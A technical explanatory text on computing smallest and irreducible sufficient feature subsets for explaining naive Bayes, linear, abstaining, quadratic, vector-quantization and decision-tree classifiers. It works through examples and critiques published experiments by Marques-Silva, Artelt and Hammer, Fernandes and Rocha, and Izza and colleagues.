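The task resembles the knapsack problem, which is to choose items of different weights and values that fit within a weight limit and have the greatest total value. That problem is NP-hard. Here the losses are the weights and the margin is the limit, but every feature has the same value, since leaving one out always shortens the explanation by one. The exchange argument depends on these equal values, because otherwise a swap that saved loss could still make the result worse. Suppose the margin is 10, the losses are 4, 5 and 8, and a user rates the benefit of leaving out each feature at 1, 1 and 5, because the last one is hard to understand. Sorting by loss leaves out the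 first two features, for a total benefit of 2, while leaving out only the third gives 5.

When the values are unequal but are small whole numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 5, dynamic programming still solves the problem in polynomial time. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that an existing dynamic programming method could already find smallest subsets for linear classifiers in cubic time, though sorting is much faster.

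### Naive Bayes as a sum

A naive Bayes classifier starts from the overall probability of each class and multiplies it by the probability, within that class, of each feature value it sees. It predicts the class with the larger product. With two classes, + and −, one can compare the products by taking the logarithm of their ratio, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

s(x) = log[P(+) / P(−)] + Σᵢ log[P(xᵢ | +) / P(xᵢ | −)].

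The prediction is + when this score is above 0. The score is additive, and each feature is categorical with a table of log-ratios, so the sorting method applies without change. The logarithm of a zero probability is undefined, so Marques-Silva and colleagues replace it with a very large negative number. The link between naive Bayes and linear classifiers is much older than research on explanations. *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (2013) credits Marvin Minsky with pointing out in 1961 that the boundary between the classes is a flat surface when the observations are yes/no.

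Marques-Silva and colleagues work through a model that predicts whether a listener is young or older from whether they like each of four radio stations. In this model, 10% of listeners are young. The example listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4.

| Station | Young who like it | Older who like it | This listener | Contribution | Lowest possible contribution | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
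| 1 | 95% | 3% | likes | 3.46 | −2.97 | 6.43 |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | dislikes | 2.95 | −2.95 | 5.90 |
| 3 | 2% | 34% | likes | −2.83 | −2.83 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | dislikes | 1.17 | −1.32 | 2.49 |

The constant is −2.19, because young listeners are rare. Adding the four contributions gives a score of 2.56, so the model predicts "young" by that margin. Station 3 has no loss, since liking it already counts towards "older" and a change could only raise the score. Freeing stations 3 and 4 gives a total loss of 2.49, just under the margin, but freeing station 2 as well would push the loss far above it. The smallest sufficient subset is therefore {1, 2}, so liking station 1 and disliking station 2 guarantee the prediction.

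The budget is tight enough that rounding could change the answer. Calculated from the original probabilities, the margin is 2.53 and the losses are 6.42, 5.89, 0 and 2.48, so the answer is the same, with about 0.05 to spare. Multiplying the probabilities directly confirms this. In the worst completion, the listener also likes station 4, and the product is 0.000361 for "young" and 0.000344 for "older". The model still predicts "young", but with only 51% confidence, compared with 93% for the actual listener. A sufficient subset guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, but the model's confidence can fall sharply.

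The admissions model described earlier fits the same pattern. Its probability of 0.9971 for the strong applicant corresponds to a margin of 5.84 on the log scale. In the worst cases given there, freeing the grades lowers the margin by 5.58, freeing work experience lowers it by 5.39, and freeing the exam and the first-time application together lowers it by 3.58. The margin stays positive after any one of these reductions but not after any two, so the applicant has three irreducible subsets. Sorting frees the exam and the first-time application and keeps work experience and grades.

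### How fast it is

Before this result, the exact method for naive Bayes was Shih and colleagues' compilation into a decision diagram, which can take exponential time and memory. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the two approaches on 37 public datasets with up to 32 features each. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on each dataset and explained 94,174 predictions. Their program never took more than a few tens of microseconds per explanation.

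The compiler handles only yes/no features, so Marques-Silva and colleagues recoded the data and retrained the classifiers. With a limit of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory per classifier, it finished on 9 of the 37, taking between 1 and 4,300 seconds, and ran out of time or memory on the other 28. The comparison is a little unfair to compilation, since one diagram serves every later instance and can answer other questions too. But even when they timed only the listing of all irreducible subsets, leaving out compilation, the diagrams were 4 to 20 times slower.

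The sampling explainers were even slower. Anchors averaged 1.55 seconds per explanation, and SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the credit for the prediction, averaged 99.58 seconds. Marques-Silva and colleagues included SHAP only for completeness, acknowledging that it is rather pointless on a model that is already a sum. For two-class naive Bayes, the exact method is also the fastest, so there is no trade-off between speed and proof.

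### Sorting with a baseline

Sorting also works when the omitted features take a fixed "off" value. Artelt and Hammer study a strict form of the pertinent positive, in which every kept feature must have exactly its original value and every other feature is zero. (The contrastive explanation method allows a kept feature to shrink.) Let y be 1 for a positive prediction and −1 for a negative one. Feature i contributes zᵢ = y·wᵢ·xᵢ if it is kept and 0 if it is omitted, and the prediction stays the same if the sum of the kept contributions plus y·b exceeds 0. Their method sorts the contributions from largest to smallest and keeps the fewest from the top that pass this test. No set of k features can have a larger total than the top k, so if the top k fail, every set of that size fails.

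On the three-feature classifier, the contributions are 3, 3 and −4 and the constant is −1, so sorting returns either feature 1 or feature 3 alone, whereas the deletion algorithm could return both. Sorting avoids that error because it never uses the result for one set to draw conclusions about larger sets.

The same method covers models whose score adds up a small quadratic for each feature, αᵢxᵢ² + qᵢxᵢ, with no products of different features. The main example is Gaussian naive Bayes, which assumes that within each class every feature follows a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, and subtracting the logarithm for one class from that for the other gives

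αᵢ = 1/(2σᵢ₋²) − 1/(2σᵢ₊²) and qᵢ = μᵢ₊/σᵢ₊² − μᵢ₋/σᵢ₋²,

where the signs in the subscripts mark the class. The terms without xᵢ go into the constant. One then sorts by y(αᵢxᵢ² + qᵢxᵢ).

Artelt and Hammer warn that for some inputs and labels no solution may exist. This can happen only when the label differs from the model's prediction, for instance when someone asks which features support the true class of a misclassified input. When the label is the model's prediction, the full set of features is always a solution, because keeping every feature reproduces the original input.

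The stricter guarantee, over all completions, is also available for these quadratic scores, because the budget argument requires only the lowest value of each gᵢ and works even when gᵢ is not a straight line. For a quadratic on a bounded range, that value is at one of the two ends or at the turning point. The same argument applies to additive neural networks, where the lowest value of each gᵢ is harder to find.

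### Classifiers that may abstain

The method works only when the decision can change in one way, by the score falling past a single threshold. Some classifiers have two thresholds and abstain when the score lies between them, so that a doctor or a loan officer can look at the case. Explaining an abstention means showing that the score cannot cross either threshold. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) computes smallest subsets for linear classifiers that abstain in this way.

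If the classifier gives an answer rather than abstaining, the margin is the distance from the score to the nearer threshold, and sorting by loss gives a smallest subset by the same proof. If it abstains, there are two margins, one for how far the score may rise and one for how far it may fall. Freeing a feature uses up some of each, so there is no longer a single loss to sort by.

Suppose a classifier abstains when the score is between −21 and 21, and an instance scores 0. Feature A can raise the score by 2 or lower it by 20. Feature B can raise it by 20 or lower it by 2. Features C and D can each move it by 10 either way. Sorting by the possible rise frees A first. The score can then fall by only 1 more before the classifier stops abstaining, so no other feature can be freed. Sorting by the possible fall frees B first, which leaves room for a rise of only 1, so again no other feature can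 be freed. But freeing C and D together moves the score by at most 20 in either direction, so the smallest sufficient subset is {A, B}.

Fernandes and Rocha replace sorting with a 0–1 integer program, an optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each feature has a variable zⱼ, which is 1 if the feature is kept. The program minimises the sum of the zⱼ under two linear constraints: the highest score of any completion must not exceed the upper threshold, and the lowest must not go below the lower one. Any solver that runs to completion returns a smallest subset. (Their definition requires the score to stay strictly between the thresholds, while the program allows it to touch them, a difference that rarely matters with real-valued data.)

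They describe this problem as NP-hard but give neither a proof nor a reference. Integer programming is NP-hard in general, but that doesn't prove this special case is. Explaining an ordinary linear classifier is also a 0–1 integer program, with one constraint, and sorting solves it.

The claim is still correct. Bampis, Escoffier and Teiller (2019), in *Multistage Knapsack*, cite a textbook theorem that it is NP-complete to decide whether K items fit within two weight limits at once, even when all items have the same value. Every such problem is the explanation problem for some abstaining classifier, in which each item becomes a feature that can lower the score by the item's first weight and raise it by its second, with the thresholds set at the two limits.

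A proof in *A PTAS for Non-Adaptive Stochastic Top-k Sum under General Combinatorial Constraints* (2026) shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from subset-sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to exactly a target T. In terms of an abstaining classifier, each number y becomes a feature that can raise the score by W + y or lower it by W − y, where W is larger than the sum of the whole list. One can then set the thresholds so that m kept features satisfy the upper one only if their numbers add up to at least T, and the lower one only if they add up to at most T. Fewer than m features never suffice, and m + 1 always do. The smallest sufficient subset therefore has m features if some m of the numbers add up to exactly T, and m + 1 otherwise.

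A result that Bampis and colleagues quote implies that one can always find, in polynomial time, an explanation of an abstention with at most one feature more than the smallest. Only deciding whether an explanation with one feature fewer exists can be hard. If the variables may be fractions instead of only 0 or 1, the program becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. With two constraints, it has an optimal solution in which at most two variables are fractional. Keeping those two features whole gives a valid sufficient subset. The fractions of them that the linear program freed add up to less than 2, so this subset has at most one feature more than the smallest.

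The problem can be NP-hard only if some features can move the score both up and down, as a number in the middle of its range can. A yes/no feature already has one of its two values, so changing it can move the score in only one direction. Yes/no features therefore split into those that can raise the score and those that can lower it, with a separate limit on how far each group may move it. Sorting each group separately gives a smallest subset.

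Classifiers with more than two classes face a similar difficulty, even if they never abstain. Each rival class has its own margin and its own set of losses, so a sufficient subset has to satisfy one constraint per rival. A three-class linear classifier has two constraints and can encode any problem with two weight limits, so finding its smallest subset is also NP-hard. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* left the complexity of naive Bayes with several classes for future work. An irreducible subset is still easy to compute in all these cases, because checking sufficiency takes only one sum per constraint.

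In practice the integer programs are small. Fernandes and Rocha trained logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers, on ten public datasets, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. They compared their method with the one in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024), which uses linear programming and guarantees an irreducible subset but not a smallest one. The largest task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in 784-pixel images from the MNIST collection. On that task the new method took 23 milliseconds to explain an ordinary prediction and 167 to explain an abstention, while the older one took more than a minute. On the other nine datasets the new method took under 6 milliseconds and the older one took between 0.17 and 4.6 seconds.

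These times are weak evidence of how much extra computation optimality requires. The older method solves one linear program per feature, but for a linear classifier with a fixed range for each feature, a sufficiency check needs only two sums. The deletion algorithm would also be fast if it used this check.

The sizes are more informative. The table shows the average number of features in an explanation for five of the ten datasets.

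| Dataset (number of features) | Answered: Fernandes and Rocha | Answered: Rocha Filho and colleagues | Abstained: Fernandes and Rocha | Abstained: Rocha Filho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart Disease (13) | 7.15 | 7.44 | 6.84 | 6.61 |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Spambase (57) | 28.20 | 30.19 | 44.03 | 48.89 |
| Sonar (60) | 42.33 | 52.44 | 39.33 | 48.80 |
| MNIST, 3 vs 8 (784) | 253.2 | 361.3 | 533.0 | 573.3 |

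On the digits, the subsets without a size guarantee were 43% larger for ordinary predictions because features were freed in the wrong order. On the breast cancer data, at most two features were usually enough, and the guarantee made no difference. Abstentions usually needed more features, as expected with two constraints to satisfy, though their MNIST average comes from only three images. Fernandes and Rocha also compared their method with Anchors, which produces much shorter rules but gives no worst-case guarantee.

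A smallest subset can still be very large. For the digits it was a third of the image on average, and for abstentions about two thirds. Logistic regression spreads its weight over many pixels, so the worst-case score when all of them can vary is far below the actual score. The margin covers only part of that difference, so many pixels must stay fixed. A list of 253 pixels is too long to be a readable reason, even with a proof that 252 would be too few.

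In the table, the method that guarantees a smallest subset averaged 6.84 features for abstentions on the Heart Disease data, while the method without the guarantee averaged 6.61. The first average could not be larger if both methods explained the same 38 patients and returned sufficient subsets. The looser inequalities in the integer program don't explain the gap, since they could only make its subsets smaller. Perhaps the two methods ran on different patients or with different settings, or rounding in the older method's solver left some of its subsets not quite sufficient. Fernandes and Rocha do not comment on the discrepancy. It doesn't affect their proof, but it is a reason for some caution about the small differences elsewhere in their results.

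## Pertinent positives by convex optimisation

Sorting finds a smallest subset only when the score is a sum of one term per feature. Many classifiers instead multiply features together or measure distances to stored examples, and for these Artelt and Hammer used convex optimisation. They objected that methods built for any model, such as the contrastive explanation method, can guarantee little about their answers, and they aimed for uniqueness and optimality by using each model's own formula. For several models they proved optimality, but only in the total size of the values kept, not the number of features kept, and the proof doesn't establish uniqueness.

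A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A convex program minimises a convex function over a convex set. Computers solve such programs quickly, because any point that no small step can improve is a global optimum. Linear programs are the simplest kind.

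### Sparsity first, then closeness

Artelt and Hammer want a pertinent positive x′ to have the same class as the input x, to have as few features switched on as possible, and to keep those features close to their original values. A feature is on if its value is more than a small tolerance ε away from the baseline, here zero. If I is the set of features that are on, the problem is to

minimise |I| and Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| over the features i in I, subject to f(x′) = f(x).

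Sorting solves the strict version, in which kept features must hold their original values. This version lets those values change, so keeping few features can conflict with keeping their values close to the original. For example, a classifier might have the score 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 4 and the input (1, 1, 1). Features 1 and 2 at their original values give a score of 1, which is enough. Feature 1 alone is enough only if its value rises above 4/3.

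Counting features also makes the problem non-convex. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) calls it "difficult to solve" and describes the existing methods as approximate. Artelt and Hammer's approximation splits it into two steps:

- **Sparsity.** Minimise ‖x′‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of x′, subject to f(x′) = f(x). This sum is convex and stands in for the number of features.
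- **Closeness.** Take the features that the sparsity step left on and minimise the sum of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| over them, subject to the same class and with all other features kept off.

The closeness step cannot change which features were chosen, so solving both steps exactly does not solve the original problem. Both objectives are convex, so each step is a convex program whenever the inputs of the required class form a convex set.

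### Which model gives which program

A linear classifier with two classes assigns one class to all inputs on one side of a flat boundary. This set is convex and defined by a linear inequality, so both steps are linear programs. With more classes, there is one flat boundary per rival class, and both steps are still linear programs.

Learning vector quantization also leads to linear programs in its basic form. Such a model stores a few labelled points, called prototypes, and gives each new input the label of the nearest one. It measures the distance from x to a prototype p as (x − p)ᵀΩ(x − p), where the matrix Ω, called the metric, sets how much each feature and each pair of features counts. With the identity matrix this is the ordinary squared distance. If all prototypes share one metric, the term xᵀΩx is the same for each of them and cancels when the model compares two distances. Prototype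 pᵢ is then nearer than pⱼ exactly when

2(pⱼ − pᵢ)ᵀΩx + pᵢᵀΩpᵢ − pⱼᵀΩpⱼ < 0,

which is linear in x. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*, had already used this cancellation to find the smallest change that alters a prediction.

A class with several prototypes can still occupy a non-convex region, with one convex piece per prototype. Artelt and Hammer solve one linear program for each piece and keep the result with the smallest norm. This finds a global optimum, but it may not be unique because two pieces can tie. Suppose there is one feature, class A has prototypes at −2 and 2, and class B has one at 0. For an input of 2, the values just above 1 and just below −1 are equally good. The algorithm replaces its current answer only when a later one is strictly better, so if it tries the prototype at −2 first, it explains the input 2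 by a value just below −1.

If each prototype has its own metric, the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundaries are curved. The same happens with quadratic classifiers such as quadratic discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian with its own spread and orientation. If the boundary is an ellipse, the inside is convex but the outside is not. Non-convex quadratic programs are NP-hard in general, so Artelt and Hammer use a heuristic, the penalty convex–concave procedure. It writes the constraint as one convex function minus another, replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current point, solves the resulting convex program, and repeats from the solution.

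The result has the right class but may be only a local optimum. Artelt and Hammer do not check the class because they state that the procedure always returns a feasible point. This claim is too strong for the solver in general. Park and Boyd (2017) describe the procedure in *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* and say that convergence and feasibility are not guaranteed, because their version allows constraint violations with an increasing penalty. For pertinent positives, feasibility is easy to guarantee. The original input already has the required class, so the procedure can start there. A convex function never lies below its tangents, so any point that satisfies the tangent version of the constraint also satisfies the real one, and a version that allows no violations never leaves the class. Running the classifier once on the result would also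 confirm its class.

One exact method nearly covers the quadratic case. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, note that a problem with a quadratic objective and a single quadratic constraint has an equivalent convex program, even if the constraint is non-convex. Two-class quadratic discriminant analysis has just one such constraint. But minimising the sum of absolute values requires extra linear constraints for each feature, so the equivalence no longer applies. It would apply to the sum of squares, but minimising that tends to leave every feature slightly on.

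### Keeping the result plausible

A very sparse x′ may not resemble anything in the data. On a set of handwritten digits, Artelt and Hammer found that the sparsest pertinent positives often had only a few pixels on, or none. This happens because the linear program has nine constraints, one for each of the other digits, and a linear program of this form always has an optimal solution with at most nine non-zero values, however many pixels the image has.

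Their remedy comes from Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*. They fit a Gaussian mixture to the data, which models the density as a sum of m bell-shaped clouds, and require x′ to lie where the density is at least some threshold. That requirement is not convex, so they replace the sum by its largest term. The points where a single cloud reaches the threshold form an ellipsoid,

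(x′ − μⱼ)ᵀΣⱼ⁻¹(x′ − μⱼ) + cⱼ ≤ δ′,

where μⱼ is the cloud's centre, Σⱼ describes its shape, and cⱼ and δ′ are constants. An ellipsoid is convex, so adding this constraint to a convex program leaves it convex. The method solves one program per cloud and keeps the best answer.

The largest term never exceeds the sum, so every accepted point has the required density under the mixture. The sum can be up to m times the largest term, so the method rejects some points that meet the original requirement. The answer is therefore optimal among the points that the stricter test accepts. The blank image usually fails this test, which rules out the empty explanation.

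In the same paper, Artelt and Hammer show a drawback of the density constraint for counterfactuals, the altered inputs that get a different class. They prove that if a classifier never makes an error, the density constraint makes the classification constraint redundant, so the counterfactual depends only on the data. The same argument applies to pertinent positives. The more accurate the model and the stricter the threshold, the more the explanation describes a typical member of the class rather than the model. On the digits, the plausible results look like digits, but Artelt and Hammer show only pictures and do not count the pixels that remain on.

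### What the linear program returns

In a convex program, every local optimum is global, but there may be more than one. If two points are optimal, so is every point on the line between them, so a program that has an optimum has either one or infinitely many. A strictly convex objective, such as the sum of squares, allows at most one. The sum of absolute values is not strictly convex, as Mousavi and Shen (2017) point out in *Solution Uniqueness of Convex Piecewise Affine Functions Based Optimization*, so uniqueness needs separate conditions. Artelt and Hammer, in their earlier paper on vector quantization, describe the solutions of their linear programs as unique "up to equivalence", which presumably means that all optimal solutions have the same objective value.

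For a linear classifier with two classes, the answer to the sparsity step has a simple formula. With y as 1 or −1 for the two classes, as before, and ignoring the tiny margin that keeps x′ off the boundary, the class condition is y(w·x′) ≥ t, where t = −yb. If the zero input already has the right class, t is not positive and the answer is zero. Otherwise, Hölder's inequality gives

t ≤ y(w·x′) ≤ max|wᵢ| · ‖x′‖₁,

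so ‖x′‖₁ is at least t / max|wᵢ|. Switching on only the feature with the largest absolute weight achieves this bound, and any amount placed on a feature with a smaller weight would add less to the score. The sparsity step therefore keeps exactly one feature, the one with the largest absolute weight, and gives it the value t/|wⱼ| with whichever sign helps the class.

This formula depends on the input x only through its class, and the same is true of the sparsity step for any other model. Artelt and Hammer write the step in terms of the part removed, δ = x − x′, which hides this, but the objective and the constraint depend only on x′ and the required class. Every input of a class therefore has the same set of optimal answers. The closeness step uses x, but only to adjust features that are already chosen.

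The three-feature classifier has weights (3, −4, 3) and bias −1, so feature 2 has the largest absolute weight. The sparsity step sets feature 2 to just below −0.25 and the other features to 0. This value is outside feature 2's allowed range of 0 to 1, and in the actual input (1, 1, 1) feature 2 counted against the positive decision. The closeness step cannot move it back towards its original value of 1, because any increase would change the class, so it stays 1.25 away. Feature 1 at its original value would also have explained the decision with one feature, and would have been exactly faithful to the input.

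This poor answer is still the program's unique optimum. *Necessary and sufficient conditions of solution uniqueness in ℓ₁ minimization* (Zhang, Yin and Cheng, 2012) gives the exact condition for uniqueness, which for a single linear constraint reduces to having one strictly largest absolute weight. Fitted weights almost never tie exactly, so the sparsity step nearly always has a unique answer for two-class linear models. A unique optimum doesn't mean that the chosen feature is the only one that could explain the decision, and here features 1 and 3 would both do so.

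The obvious fix is to confine each x′ᵢ to the range between zero and its original value, as the contrastive explanation method does. A linear program can easily include these limits. On the three-feature classifier, however, they bring back the tie between features 1 and 3 under the L1 penalty, and here no L2 penalty breaks it. Every point on the line segment from (1/3, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1/3) is optimal, so the solver may return a point with one feature on or two. If both are on, the closeness step restores both to 1, and the explanation has twice as many features as it needs. Zhang and colleagues warn that such ties "cause ambiguity for feature identification".

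Confinement exposes a second weakness. The sum of absolute values is a poor substitute for a count when features differ in size. Suppose the score is 5x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₃ − 1 and the input is (0.1, 0.1, 1). Feature 3 alone contributes 3, which is enough to keep the score positive. But the program minimises the sum, so it first uses the features that add the most score per unit of value. It takes all of feature 1, all of feature 2 and a thirtieth of feature 3, for a sum of 0.233, whereas using feature 3 alone would need 0.333. This optimum is unique and uses all three features. The closeness step then restores them to their original values, so the explanation is the entire input.

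For linear classifiers with two classes, minimising the sum of x′ᵢ/xᵢ instead solves the problem. Each feature then adds 1 to the total at full strength, so the program fills features in order of contribution, as sorting does. In the example it switches on only feature 3. Rounding the optimal total up to a whole number gives the size of the smallest baseline-sufficient subset. With more classes, the rounded total is only a lower bound on that size, because several features may be partly on.

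### The experiments

Artelt and Hammer tested the two-step algorithm on four public datasets: Iris (4 measurements of flowers), Wine (13 chemical measurements), house prices in Ames, Iowa (9 features, classified by whether the price is at least $160,000), and Breast Cancer (30 measurements from tumour samples). They rescaled every feature to have an average of zero. In three-fold cross-validation, they trained each model on two thirds of the data and explained its predictions on the remaining third, holding out each third in turn. They left out inputs with the same predicted class as the zero input, because their explanations would be empty.

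They also computed a pertinent negative for each input (the change with the smallest sum of absolute values that gives a different class) and counted the features it shares with the pertinent positive. The table gives the average number of features left on in the pertinent positive, with the average number shared in brackets.

| Dataset (features) | Logistic regression | Quadratic discriminant analysis | Learning vector quantization |
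|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | 1 (1) | 2.62 (2.62) | 1 (0) |
| House prices (9) | 1 (1) | 3.32 (3.32) | 1 (1) |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 1 (1) | 12.62 (12.62) | 1 (0.04) |
| Wine (13) | 1 (1) | 5.30 (5.30) | 1.55 (1.10) |

Artelt and Hammer take the large number of features switched off as a sign that the method works. For logistic regression, it switched off 3 of 4, 8 of 9, 29 of 30 and 12 of 13 features every time. On the two-class datasets, Hölder's inequality guarantees this result for any data and any weights. Since only one class was left to explain, every prediction by a given trained model had the same feature as its explanation. Iris and Wine have three classes in their standard form, so the programs for those datasets could have kept two features, but they kept one.

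They also call the overlap between the two explanations "relatively small" and consider this an advantage, since explanations with different features give the user more information. The overlap was one feature out of thirty, but the pertinent positive of a logistic regression model had only one feature, and the pertinent negative always changed that same one. This too is inevitable for two classes, because the smallest change that reverses a linear decision is also to the feature with the largest absolute weight. Feature 2 appears in both explanations for the three-feature classifier.

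The overlap was also complete for quadratic discriminant analysis. On all four datasets, the average number of shared features equals the average number kept. Since the shared features are a subset of the kept ones, the two sets must have been the same for practically every input. The pertinent negatives may have changed nearly every feature, which would explain the overlap, but Artelt and Hammer don't report how many they changed. Only learning vector quantization, on Iris and Breast Cancer, produced explanations about different features.

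For logistic regression, Artelt and Hammer compared the number of features their algorithm returned with the strict optimum, which sorting finds exactly. The numbers agreed on every dataset, and they call this "a strong indicator" of the algorithm's power. On two-class data the algorithm would always have returned one feature, so the agreement shows that one feature at its original value was enough in these datasets. On the classifier with weights (3, 2, 2) and bias −4, the algorithm would also have returned one feature, but the strict optimum has two. Even when the numbers agree, the features may differ.

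The distances to the original values are better evidence. For a two-class linear classifier, the closeness step either restores the single kept feature to its original value or can't move it at all. On house prices, the average distance fell from 0.53 to 0.00, so the feature with the largest weight was enough at its original value, and the final answer was also a strict optimum. The average fell from 0.61 to 0.00 on Wine and from 0.62 to 0.01 on Iris, but on Breast Cancer it was 0.89 both before and after. Either the most heavily weighted feature was not enough at its original value for almost every tumour, and the one-feature strict optimum must have used another measurement, or the solver failed on the closeness step. Artelt and Hammer suspect badly chosen model settings.

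The closeness step helped quadratic discriminant analysis most, cutting the average distance from 9.42 to 0.61 on Breast Cancer and from 3.54 to 0.45 on Wine. These models also kept the most features, but we cannot tell how many were necessary, because the solver is a heuristic and the paper has no exact answer for comparison.

Artelt and Hammer list among their contributions that "for most settings, we obtain unique explanations". They report the number of features, the distances and the overlap, but no test of uniqueness. For two-class logistic regression, the claim is very probably true of the sparsity step because of Hölder's inequality. This uniqueness is weak, since every input in the class has the same explanation. They acknowledge that the strict optimum may not be unique, although its size is. A general test of uniqueness has to compare sets of features, not just solutions of one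 program.

### What a convex formulation makes easy

Unlike the general method it was meant to replace, this approach has no penalty weights to tune. The user sets only two small tolerances and, for plausible results, the density threshold and the number of clouds. The linear program also guarantees that the point it returns has the right class, whereas a penalty method only encourages this.

Using the form of the model improves quality as well as speed. In Artelt and Hammer's earlier experiments on vector quantization, the model-specific programs ran between 1.5 and 158 times faster than two general-purpose optimisers and found smaller changes in every comparison. With prototype-specific metrics, the general-purpose optimisers found no answer in 5% to 60% of cases. These experiments covered pertinent negatives, but the constraints for pertinent positives have the same form.

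A user can add constraints without making the problem harder, provided that they are linear or convex. The same paper gives an example of finding changes that would move a house from the expensive class to the cheap one. The unconstrained solution was a house with 366 square feet on the first floor and 1,824 on the second. Requiring the second floor to be no larger than the first gave 1,454 square feet on each. The constraint corrected only the fault it addressed. The resulting house is possible, but its living area is almost twice that of the original, which would not normally make a house cheaper.

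Adding constraints can also show which features a decision needs. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its model's refusal of a loan has a pertinent positive that doesn't involve the applicant's postcode. The bank can fix the postcode at its default, confine every other feature to the range between its default and its actual value, and run the linear program. If the program has no solution, the solver proves this, and every baseline-sufficient subset must include the postcode.

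## Decision trees and tree ensembles: irreducible is easy, smallest is hard

Sorting works for linear classifiers because each feature adds its own term to a score. A decision tree instead applies a series of tests, each on one feature, and the result of each test determines the next, until the input reaches a leaf that gives the class. The effect of a feature depends on the values of the others, so no single ranking of the features shows which ones to keep. An irreducible subset is still easy to compute, because the paths from the root to the leaves cover every way of reaching each class. Finding a smallest sufficient subset is NP-hard even for a single tree.

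Suppose a bank decides on small loans with this tree, which has five leaves:

- Steady job?
  - Yes: guarantor?
    - Yes: **approve**
    - No: savings?
      - Yes: **approve**
      - No: **refuse**
  - No: guarantor?
    - Yes: **approve**
    - No: **refuse**

A loan applicant has a steady job, a guarantor and savings. The decision tree tests the job, then the guarantor, and approves the loan without testing the savings. The features tested on an input's path always form a sufficient subset, because any input that agrees on them follows the same path to the same leaf. So {job, guarantor} is sufficient, but it is not irreducible. The tree approves anyone with a guarantor, employed or not, so {guarantor} is sufficient by itself.

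### Redundant tests on a path

People often take the path as the explanation of a tree's decision, which is a large part of why trees are considered interpretable. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found redundant paths, which contain features the decision does not need, in most of the example trees from textbooks and surveys and in trees from several learning programs. Some of these programs search for the best possible small tree so that people can read it. In published trees of that kind, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant.

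One of those trees has a path with five yes/no tests, which only the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) follows. Trying all eight combinations of features 1, 2 and 4 confirms that features 3 and 5 are enough to guarantee the input's class, so three of the five conditions on the path are unnecessary. In trees for more complex datasets, the unnecessary features sometimes outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

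A better learning algorithm would not always remove redundant conditions from a decision tree's paths, because for some functions every tree has them. Izza and colleagues prove this with the function that is 1 if at least one of m yes/no features is 1. Any tree for this function must keep testing features while every answer is 0, since the remaining features could still decide the class. It therefore has a path with m − 1 zeros followed by a single 1, and that last feature alone is sufficient. Izza and colleagues also prove that a tree has no redundant path only if the conditions on every path are irreducible, which few functions allow.

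A redundant path is still a correct explanation, but it can mislead readers. An applicant told "you have a steady job and a guarantor" may well conclude, wrongly, that they would have been refused without the job.

### One list for each opposing leaf

We can find the necessary features from the opposing leaves, which are the leaves whose class differs from the input's. For each one, we list the features whose values in the input fail a test on the path to that leaf. The loan tree has two refusing leaves, so the applicant has two lists.

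| Refusing leaf | Conditions on its path | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|---|
| First | job, no guarantor, no savings | {guarantor, savings} |
| Second | no job, no guarantor | {job, guarantor} |

A subset of features is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every list. If it contains none of the features in some list, we can change all of those features to the values the opposing leaf requires, and the new input reaches that leaf without any change to the subset. If it contains a feature from every list, every completion fails at least one test on the path to each opposing leaf, so none reaches an opposing leaf. The argument also works for numerical features once we delete paths with contradictory conditions.

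A hitting set contains at least one member of every list. In the loan tree, {guarantor} and {job, savings} are both hitting sets. Neither feature can be dropped from {job, savings}, because job is not in the first list and savings is not in the second. The applicant therefore has two irreducible subsets, and {guarantor} is the smaller. The other, {job, savings}, includes a feature that the tree never tested for this applicant.

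Each list is also useful in itself, because it is a set of changes that would reverse the decision. This applicant would be refused after losing the guarantor and either the savings or the job. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a tree that uses four yes/no features to distinguish Cattleya orchids from other orchids. For a plant with all four features, the path tests all of them. The lists are {4}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, so the irreducible subsets are {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}.

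Izza and colleagues prove that for any model, not just trees, the irreducible subsets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sets of changes that reverse the decision, as long as sufficiency is monotonic. Trees are special because they have no more lists than leaves, so a program can write down all the lists in one pass. The shortest list is the smallest change that reverses the decision.

### Finding an irreducible subset

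The sufficiency check for a tree takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Barceló and colleagues delete every branch that the kept features rule out, then check whether all the leaves still reachable have the same class. The deletion algorithm therefore finds an irreducible subset in polynomial time. In the experiments by Izza and colleagues, the time was negligible.

They recommend starting the deletion algorithm from the features on the path instead of from all the features. The result is then a shortened version of the path that holds for every input following that path. It can also use the path's own conditions, such as "income above 30,000", which are more informative than the applicant's exact income. For the loan applicant, the algorithm starts with {job, guarantor} and always returns {guarantor}. If it started with all three features and tried to drop the guarantor first,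 it would return {job, savings}.

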